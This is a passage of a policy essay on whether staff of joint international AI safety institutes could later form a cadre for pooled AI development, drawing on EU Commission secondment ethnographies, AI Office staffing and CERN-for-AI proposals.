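The anthropologist Cris Shore did fieldwork at the European Commission's headquarters in 1993 and again from 1995 to 1997. Renita Thedvall worked as a trainee in the Commission's employment department in autumn 2001, and during 2002 she followed the Swedish delegation to the EU's Employment Committee, where national officials and the Commission negotiate. In *Researching the Eurocrats*, Shore and Thedvall return to their field notes from those years, now treating them as historical material.

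The Commission made some deliberate efforts to socialize newcomers. A month into the job, Thedvall attended an induction course for a mixed group of new arrivals. The head of the department welcomed them with a talk about the European project and predicted that the EU would become a proper federal union within a decade or two.

Daily life probably had more effect than speeches. Officials worked within a small district, lived in the same few suburbs and often sent their children to the same European School. They spoke a mixture of French and English, full of acronyms that outsiders could not follow. At a dinner in March 1996, Shore noticed that the guests, who came from several countries, carefully avoided mentioning one another's nationality but felt free to criticise the Belgians.

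Language could also divide people. Some French speakers insisted on speaking French in meetings, although not everyone fully understood it and secondees were often more comfortable in English. Secondees complained that they did the same job as senior-grade officials but could not represent the Commission, and that lower-ranking permanent staff did not always respect them. Secondees from the Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Britain found it harder to adjust to a hierarchy modelled on the French civil service.

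These differences can encourage national stereotypes. If a Danish secondee takes a question straight to the director, a French colleague may put it down to Danish bad manners, while the Dane may think the French are obsessed with rank, though both are following the rules of the civil service that trained them. Shore and Thedvall cite several ethnographies that found Commission staff interpreting one another's behaviour through such stereotypes, including a 1993 report by the anthropologists Marc Abélès, Irène Bellier and Maryon McDonald. That report also observed that the Commission's leaders kept nationality relevant, for example by bringing in secondees and fast-tracking national appointees to top posts.

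National networks were easy to find in the Commission. The head of the employment department regularly invited compatriots on the staff for drinks, and trainees had clubs based on nationality. Above a certain grade, permanent officials usually needed their government's support to be promoted. Shore came to see the Commission as full of factions and informal networks, many of them national, and one insider said there were "mafias" everywhere. Shore was there shortly before the 1999 scandal, so this picture may be worse than one drawn after the reforms that followed.

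Officials do not always use contacts from their own country to serve that country. In 2002 a Swedish permanent official in the Commission's employment department met a member of the Swedish delegation and asked for Sweden's support in a dispute with the Commission's economics department. The employment department wanted to publish its annual employment package in November, but the economics department wanted to hold the package until February and issue it with the economics department's guidelines. In a survey that counted contacts with home, this meeting would have been recorded as a sign of national influence.

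Thedvall also watched secondees at work. Thom, a Dutch secondee, came into the office to discuss a table comparing national labour markets, because governments had begun to complain about their figures. "Everybody wants good numbers," he said. Abigail, a British secondee, joked that they should have put the table in the supporting document, where governments might have missed it. Thedvall concluded that both understood the governments' worries but put the EU's perspective first because they were working for the Commission.

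Nobody had asked Thom and Abigail about their loyalties, so they had less reason to give the approved answer than they would have had in a survey. But the notes don't record whether the Dutch or British government was among those complaining. If neither was, their amusement at the governments' vanity is weak evidence that they had become less loyal to their own.

Shore and Thedvall doubt that socialization in Brussels goes very deep. They ask whether it is more about "fitting in" than permanently changing loyalties, and they describe European identity as dependent on the situation. Some officials they met were committed to the European interest, some stayed close to their national government, and others were disillusioned but could not afford to give up the salary. This is close to what role playing predicts, but the fieldwork can't settle the question because neither researcher followed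 secondees home to see which habits they kept.

### When the shared data rank the members

The physicists at CERN could settle many of their disputes with test results, but the Employment Committee argued over data. In autumn 2001 the committee was developing indicators of the quality of working life in each country. Governments worked out in advance how they would look in the resulting tables and negotiated accordingly. The committee once spent three hours writing a progress statement of a few paragraphs, after its British chair announced that nobody would leave until it was finished.

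The committee's members shared a task and data, as the physicists did, but each indicator would make some governments look better than others, whereas no country gains or loses from the mass of a particle. The physicists also fought when the choice of detector created winners and losers. A common instrument and shared data can therefore sustain cooperation without any change of national loyalty, but mainly where everyone needs the instrument and no country has a stake in the results. Safety tests that compare AI models from different member countries would be more like the labour-market table than the physicists' measurements.

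Secrecy would also make it harder for experts at a joint AI safety institute to trust one another as CERN's physicists did. The physicists' trust came partly from the fact that each group regularly showed the others its results and problems, and their findings had little military value. A government might not let its experts tell colleagues from a rival country about a dangerous ability of an unreleased AI model. Those colleagues would then have to take the experts' word for much of their work, which CERN's physicists seldom had to do.

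## Whether joint AI safety institutes would supply staff for pooled AI development

Governments have not yet set up a joint AI safety institute whose staff might later build AI together. As of late 2026, the nearest equivalents are an international network of national institutes, which test AI systems together from their own countries, and the EU's AI Office in Brussels, where people from many countries work side by side. How these bodies find and keep staff gives some idea of how many people a joint institute could supply for pooled development and what skills they would have.

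### Who does joint AI safety work now

The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held as they completed their first joint guidance on evaluating AI systems.

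The network's third joint test, in 2025, is a good example of how members divide the work. It covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants took tasks from public datasets, Kenya wrote ten more, and members translated them from English into eight other languages. Singapore then ran the tests on two AI models and had two other models judge the results. Contributors elsewhere used guides from Singapore to check those judgments in their own languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

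Britain led the cybersecurity part. The AI Office was one of three members that ran those evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

This is real cooperation, but much less intense than at CERN. One of the harder joint decisions in Singapore's part was how much of the tools' code to translate, which the participants had to discuss before they agreed. Experts can settle a question like that in a few calls, without sharing a laboratory.

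Many of the contributors were not civil servants either. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Australia drew on the Gradient Institute, two companies (Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs) and the data research arm of the national science agency. The US is a member of the network but did not take part in this test, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

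The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and evaluates the most capable models, is closer to a joint institute. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

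Seconded staff seem to play a fairly small part in the AI Office's technical work. In May 2024 the European Commission (2024) asked governments for 20 secondees for the new office, but only six were to be technology specialists, and the rest were to be lawyers and policy specialists. For 2027 the Commission expects to fill about 40 posts with contract agents, whom it employs itself. Only EU citizens can apply for these posts (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

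The table compares the arrangements, including the AI Office's Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report. The panel's 60 independent experts advise on the most capable models, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The safety report is a research review written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

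| Joint work | Who employs the experts | For how long | Shared workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's joint tests | National institutes, research bodies and companies | One test at a time | No |
| AI Office contract agents | The European Commission | One year, extendable to six in total | Yes |
| AI Office secondees | Their home organisation | One or two years at first, normally up to four | Yes |
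| AI Office Scientific Panel | Their own employers | Two-year terms as advisers | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Their own employers, often universities | One edition at a time | No |

Only the AI Office has experts from several countries working together daily for years, and it seems to hire most of its technical staff instead of taking them on secondment. The findings about secondees therefore apply directly to only a few of the people who do joint AI safety work today.

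### What proposals for a common laboratory say about staff

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different institutions. Chatham House, a British policy institute, discusses a body that would research AI safety but probably not control the most capable systems. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European institution that would build such systems.

Juijn and colleagues plan for 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 each per year. The three-year total of €4.5 billion is about a seventh of the whole budget, most of which would pay for chips and buildings. They want a single centre for researchers because experts are scarce, and cite an estimate that 55 per cent of top AI talent is in the US and UK. They would start by appointing famous scientists who could attract others, as the British and American safety institutes did. The head of infrastructure would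 probably have to come from a large technology company.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds a plan for organising the staff. Partner institutions across Europe would carry out most of the open research. In-house teams would do the sensitive work and train the largest models, because these tasks need people who have worked together for a long time. Programmes would last five to seven years, so even a secondee who stayed for four years, the European Commission's normal maximum, would leave before the end of one.

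These plans rely mainly on recruiting scientists from industry and universities. The link to safety institutes is much looser. Chatham House recommends building on what the existing institutes have achieved, and Juijn and colleagues treat them as a model for hiring. To get from there to a cadre that moves from joint testing to joint development, one has to supply several steps that none of these proposals argues for in full. The following reconstruction of the claim has six premises:

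1. Experts at a joint institute work together closely.
2. They come to trust one another's work, or to put the common institution first.
3. This trust or loyalty lasts after they leave.
4. They are still available when a development project starts.
5. Skill in testing AI systems is useful for building and running them.
6. Governments let them join the project.

Some people who want more public expertise in AI doubt that a central institution is the way to build it. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries signed a call for stronger controls on the most advanced AI and proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call for independent testing but would rather build expertise in many places and connect it through common standards, as engineers did for the internet. That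 could produce many people able to work together, but they would not have spent years in the same building, which the usual argument for a cadre depends on.

### Close work and trust under secrecy

A joint institute with its own laboratories could bring experts much closer together than the network does. Two evaluators might spend a month finding out why a model passes a test in Singapore but fails it in Paris, and learn a lot about each other's habits. CERN's experience suggests that working together on a hard task can create solidarity among people with different employers.

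Secrecy would limit this. In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, partners' access would depend on how far the institution trusts them and what security clearance they hold, and teams doing sensitive work would collaborate very little with outsiders. If a safety institute followed the same rule, its closest-knit teams would consist of people whose governments already trusted one another, while experts from other countries would do the routine tests.

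Evaluators also have good reasons not to share everything with one another. AISI reports that Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as test material on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. A developer of frontier models would particularly need people who had worked on those hazards, but colleagues from other countries would see the least of their work.

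Working trust, meaning a willingness to rely on someone's results without redoing them, seems more likely to develop than a new loyalty, because it needs only experience of that person's work. An evaluator who has watched a Japanese colleague report a serious flaw in a Japanese model has good reason to believe that colleague's next report, whatever either of them thinks about international institutions. This is an inference from how people work together. Research on secondees has mostly measured loyalties and roles, and no one has shown that this kind of trust develops among AI evaluators.

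People who trust a colleague may not trust that colleague's government. *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (NetNewsLedger, November 2026) reported that the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. A French evaluator could trust an American colleague completely and still wonder who had decided what they were allowed to say.

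Trust is useful later only if people also stay in touch, and many of the Dutch secondees did not. But an evaluator who returned to a national institute would probably meet former colleagues again in the next joint test. Methods can also carry over. After their second joint test, the network's members decided to use two AI judges instead of one and to record more about the quality of each answer, and they did both in the third test.

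But methods in this field go out of date quickly. For the third test, participants had to turn questions written for chatbots into tasks for agents because few suitable datasets existed.

### Pay and competition for experts

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Companies could also outbid most home organisations. Hiring at the AI Office took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

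Public institutions have still attracted some very good people. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. Simon Möller moved from Google to the AI Office and later contributed to the third joint test. People also move between the public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the British institute to the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people from the AI Office went to the British institute in 2025. This small international job market already provides some of what supporters of a cadre hope for, though nobody planned it for that purpose.

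Chatham House suggests that access to models matters as well as pay. If a public institute knew less about the newest systems than the companies, some researchers would find it a dull place to work. They might also learn less about the risks than safety researchers inside a company.

Former evaluators who go to companies could still work on pooled development later. The project that Juijn and colleagues propose would have an average of €500,000 a year to spend on each member of staff, so it could hire some of these evaluators after they had learned how to build frontier systems. But it could also recruit company engineers who had never worked for a joint institute, and the better it pays, the less it needs governments to prepare staff in advance.

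### From testing models to building them

Testing overlaps with development in several ways. A developer has to find out what a new model can do, including by drawing out abilities it does not show at first. It must also attack its own systems to find weaknesses, protect them from theft and decide whether they are safe to release. Someone who had done this work at a joint institute could start doing it for a common project within weeks. Petropoulos and colleagues also want an independent board of experts to oversee the scaling and deployment of models, and experienced evaluators would be obvious candidates.

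Training a frontier model requires other skills. Juijn and colleagues want about 200,000 advanced chips on at most five sites, linked by very fast connections. People who run such a system must keep thousands of machines working together for months and find out why a training run has gone wrong. The third joint test gave its participants no practice in this. They tested finished models, and the agents in Singapore's part used simulated tools.

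Some evaluators know how to build models. In its latest call for contract agents, the European Commission invites applications from specialists in large-scale training and computing infrastructure as well as experts in testing. But these specialists would mostly have learned their skills before they arrived. If a joint institute hires an engineer from Google who later joins a pooled development project, the institute has kept that engineer in public service for a few years but has not taught them to build models.

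Evaluation experience may become more useful to developers. If AI systems do more of the programming and research, people on a development project will spend more of their time checking those systems' work. That would favour former evaluators for many jobs, though perhaps not for running the data centres.

### Whether governments would let them go

Governments that had agreed to pay for a common project would want it to succeed, so they would have some reason to release good people. Someone who had already been seconded abroad would be an easy choice, because their ministry would know what a secondment involved and security officials would have vetted them.

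Governments might still refuse to supply staff if they needed their few evaluators to assess models sold at home. They have also used their power over secondees' return and reappointment when a post became politically important, as in the cases of Yakimetz and the Chinese reporters at the United Nations.

Membership rules could exclude many candidates. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the founding members should be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. An American evaluator who had spent three years at a joint safety institute with colleagues from these countries might be unable to follow them to the project. Chatham House points out that most leading AI companies are in the US and China, whose rivalry makes any common institution harder to set up.

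Companies could object too. They let outsiders test unreleased models partly because those outsiders are not competitors. Chatham House warns that thorough testing may require the ability to copy a model, which could harm its owner. If a company knew that an institute's staff were likely to build a rival model later, it would have good reason to show them less. A government that openly presented a joint safety institute as the first stage of pooled development could therefore damage the institute's main work.

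Governments could reduce this problem by requiring a break between testing a company's unreleased models and working for a competing project. A one-year break would protect the companies better than a promise of confidentiality, but someone would have to pay the evaluator for that year, and their knowledge would become less current.

### A cadre without a change of loyalty

The six premises are much easier to satisfy if the members of a cadre only need shared skills, methods and acquaintances. They would know how to run the same tests, whom to ask about a strange result and whose work to check twice. They could still be completely loyal to their own countries.

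Suppose a common project offers jobs to two former secondees from the same ministry. Both would have to take a small pay cut, and the ministry would rather keep them. One accepts anyway because she cares so much about the common institution. The other liked his foreign colleagues and knows the work just as well, but he stays at the ministry until the project matches his salary and the ministry consents. Only the first belongs to a cadre in the sense of people loyal to a common institution, but a project with enough money and the support of its member governments could hire both.

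Loyalty would matter more in a serious dispute. If a government ordered its nationals to come home, the second expert would probably go. A project would be foolish to rely on convictions formed in an earlier job to keep its experts. It would do better to employ its most important people directly and make sure that no single country supplied everyone who understood a critical system.

Evaluators can sometimes share methods without secondment. The network's new guidance explains how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and keep records so that others can compare results. An evaluator in Nairobi and one in Paris could both follow it and understand each other's work before meeting. This is close to what Komaitis wants, and it would cost less than a joint institute. But working together is a better way than reading a manual to learn which colleagues stay calm when a test goes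 wrong just before a deadline.

### A hypothetical institute with 150 secondees

Suppose a joint AI safety institute has 150 secondees on three-year terms, with their starting dates spread evenly. Then 50 leave each year, or 250 over five years. These figures are invented, and such an institute would be large by present standards. It would have twice as many secondees as the AI Office's two enforcement units have staff.

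The number of people from the 250 who could join a common development project is 250 multiplied by three proportions: the share who still work in AI, for any employer; the share of those who have skills the project needs; and the share of that group who are both willing and free to join.

| Case | Still working in AI | Of these, have the skills | Of these, willing and free to join | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
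| Low | 50% | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| Middle | 70% | 40% | 40% | 28 |
| High | 90% | 70% | 70% | 110 |

In the middle case, a joint institute would supply 28 people (250 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4). That is enough for a useful safety team, or to lead several teams, but it is less than 1 per cent of the 3,000 staff whom Juijn and colleagues want. Even in the high case, the institute would supply under 4 per cent. It could provide some of a common project's first and most trusted staff, but the project would have to recruit nearly everyone else elsewhere.

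The example also suggests that governments should focus less on keeping former secondees in AI work than on increasing the share who have suitable skills or are willing and free to join. In the middle case, keeping every former secondee in AI work would raise the number of recruits from 28 to 40, while doubling either of those shares would raise it to 56.

Each proportion applies only to the people left after the previous step. This matters because the engineers most able to build frontier models are also the ones companies most want to hire, so they may be less willing to join. Suppose 40 per cent of all former secondees would be willing to join, but only 20 per cent of the skilled ones. If there were 70 skilled former secondees, a planner who used the higher figure would expect 28 recruits and get 14.

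Forty-two per cent of former Dutch secondees felt strongly loyal to the Commission when surveyed, but nobody had asked them the same question during their secondment. The figure describes how one group felt at one time, so we can't use it as a retention rate and conclude that 105 of the 250 would stay loyal. Someone who feels loyal to an old employer may also have the wrong skills for a new one, or a job they do not want to leave.

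A project could also recruit directly from the 150 secondees still at the institute. All of them work in AI, so only the middle case's other two rates apply, and the project would get 24 people, nearly as many as from five years of leavers. Their skills and contacts would be up to date. But the institute would lose about one in six of its secondees at once, probably including some of its best, just when the new project's models needed outside testing.

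The timetable may be a bigger problem than the numbers. If an institute opened in January 2027 and took in 50 secondees a year, its first group would leave at the end of 2029 and its 250th secondee at the end of 2033. Several prominent forecasters now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers by about 2028. If they are right, the decisions governments wanted a cadre for may come before any secondee has finished a first term. If AI reaches that level at least five years later than they expect, the earlier groups could be ready in time.

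AI has advanced faster than some plans assumed. Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that highly capable autonomous agents might arrive within a few years, and by the following year the network was already testing agents. A government that thought a common project might be necessary before 2030 would do better to start with people who already work at the British institute, the AI Office and the other members of the network. They could begin joint work within months, without waiting for a new institute to open and its first secondees to leave.

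### Design choices and their costs

Permanent posts would be the most direct way to keep experts available. Permanent staff would keep their skills current, train newcomers and depend less on a ministry at home. If the hypothetical institute made 50 of its 150 posts permanent, about 167 secondees would still leave the other 100 posts over five years. That is 83 fewer former secondees, but the institute would have 50 people with long experience of working together. But it would have to pay their salaries and pensions itself, and governments might resent losing these experts.

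Fixed-term contracts with the institute are a compromise. The AI Office's contract agents can stay for up to six years and have no ministry to return to. But a one-year first contract is a poor offer for someone who would have to move to another country, particularly if a company is offering a permanent job. The EU citizenship requirement also limits whom the Office can hire. Britain's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, which Transformer suggests is one reason it grew faster than the AI Office. A joint institute could do the same for work that does not involve secrets, although member governments might wonder why they were paying to employ other countries' citizens.

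Younger recruits may take on more of an institution's outlook, if Hooghe's result for officials who joined before 30 applies to them. But they would need more supervision, and few could lead a large project straight afterwards. They would probably be the first to leave for companies, because they have fewer ties and the most to gain from a high salary early on.

Longer terms would allow more time for trust to develop and would fit better with programmes of five to seven years. But fewer people would gain experience of the institute. With five-year terms, 30 of 150 secondees would leave each year, so five years would yield 150 former secondees instead of 250. Home organisations would also be without their experts for longer and would find it harder to fit them back in. An institute could offer three years, with an optional two-year extension for people working on tasks that suffer most from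 a change of staff. It would have to decide on extensions itself, without a government veto.

A right to return makes volunteering less risky, but it also keeps the secondee dependent on the home organisation. Governments could weaken that dependence by guaranteeing a post at the same grade somewhere in the public service, rather than in the secondee's old department. An evaluator who had annoyed one ministry could then go to another, or to the national testing institute. Governments would have to keep suitable posts open, and departments would complain about taking people they had not chosen.

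Before a secondment begins, a government could also promise to release the person again if the member states later approve a common project. This would address one of the weakest steps in the argument for a cadre and require almost nothing of the government until then. A government might break the promise in a crisis, so a project should not rely on the promise for staff it cannot replace.

The cheapest measure would be an alumni roster recording each former secondee's skills, security clearances and when they last did technical work. The network could keep it, since its members already organise tests together. The roster would soon go out of date, but inviting all 250 former secondees to a week of joint testing each year would keep it current and refresh their skills. That would take 1,250 working days a year, or about six full-time jobs, plus travel. Employers would have to release people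 for the week, and companies might agree only if their staff kept away from competitors' models.

Recruiters would also want the roster, as would a foreign intelligence service looking for people who know the weaknesses of advanced models. The institute would need to restrict access to it and let former secondees remove their names.

None of these measures would teach evaluators to build a frontier model. For that, an institute could give some secondees a year in a team that trains smaller models for safety research, or place them at public computing centres. They would learn how training runs fail and how to fix them, although at a much smaller scale than in a frontier project. The institute would need more chips and engineers and would have less time for testing. It would also look more like a future competitor to the companies whose models it wanted to examine, so it would be safer to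 keep the people who train models away from those companies' confidential material.
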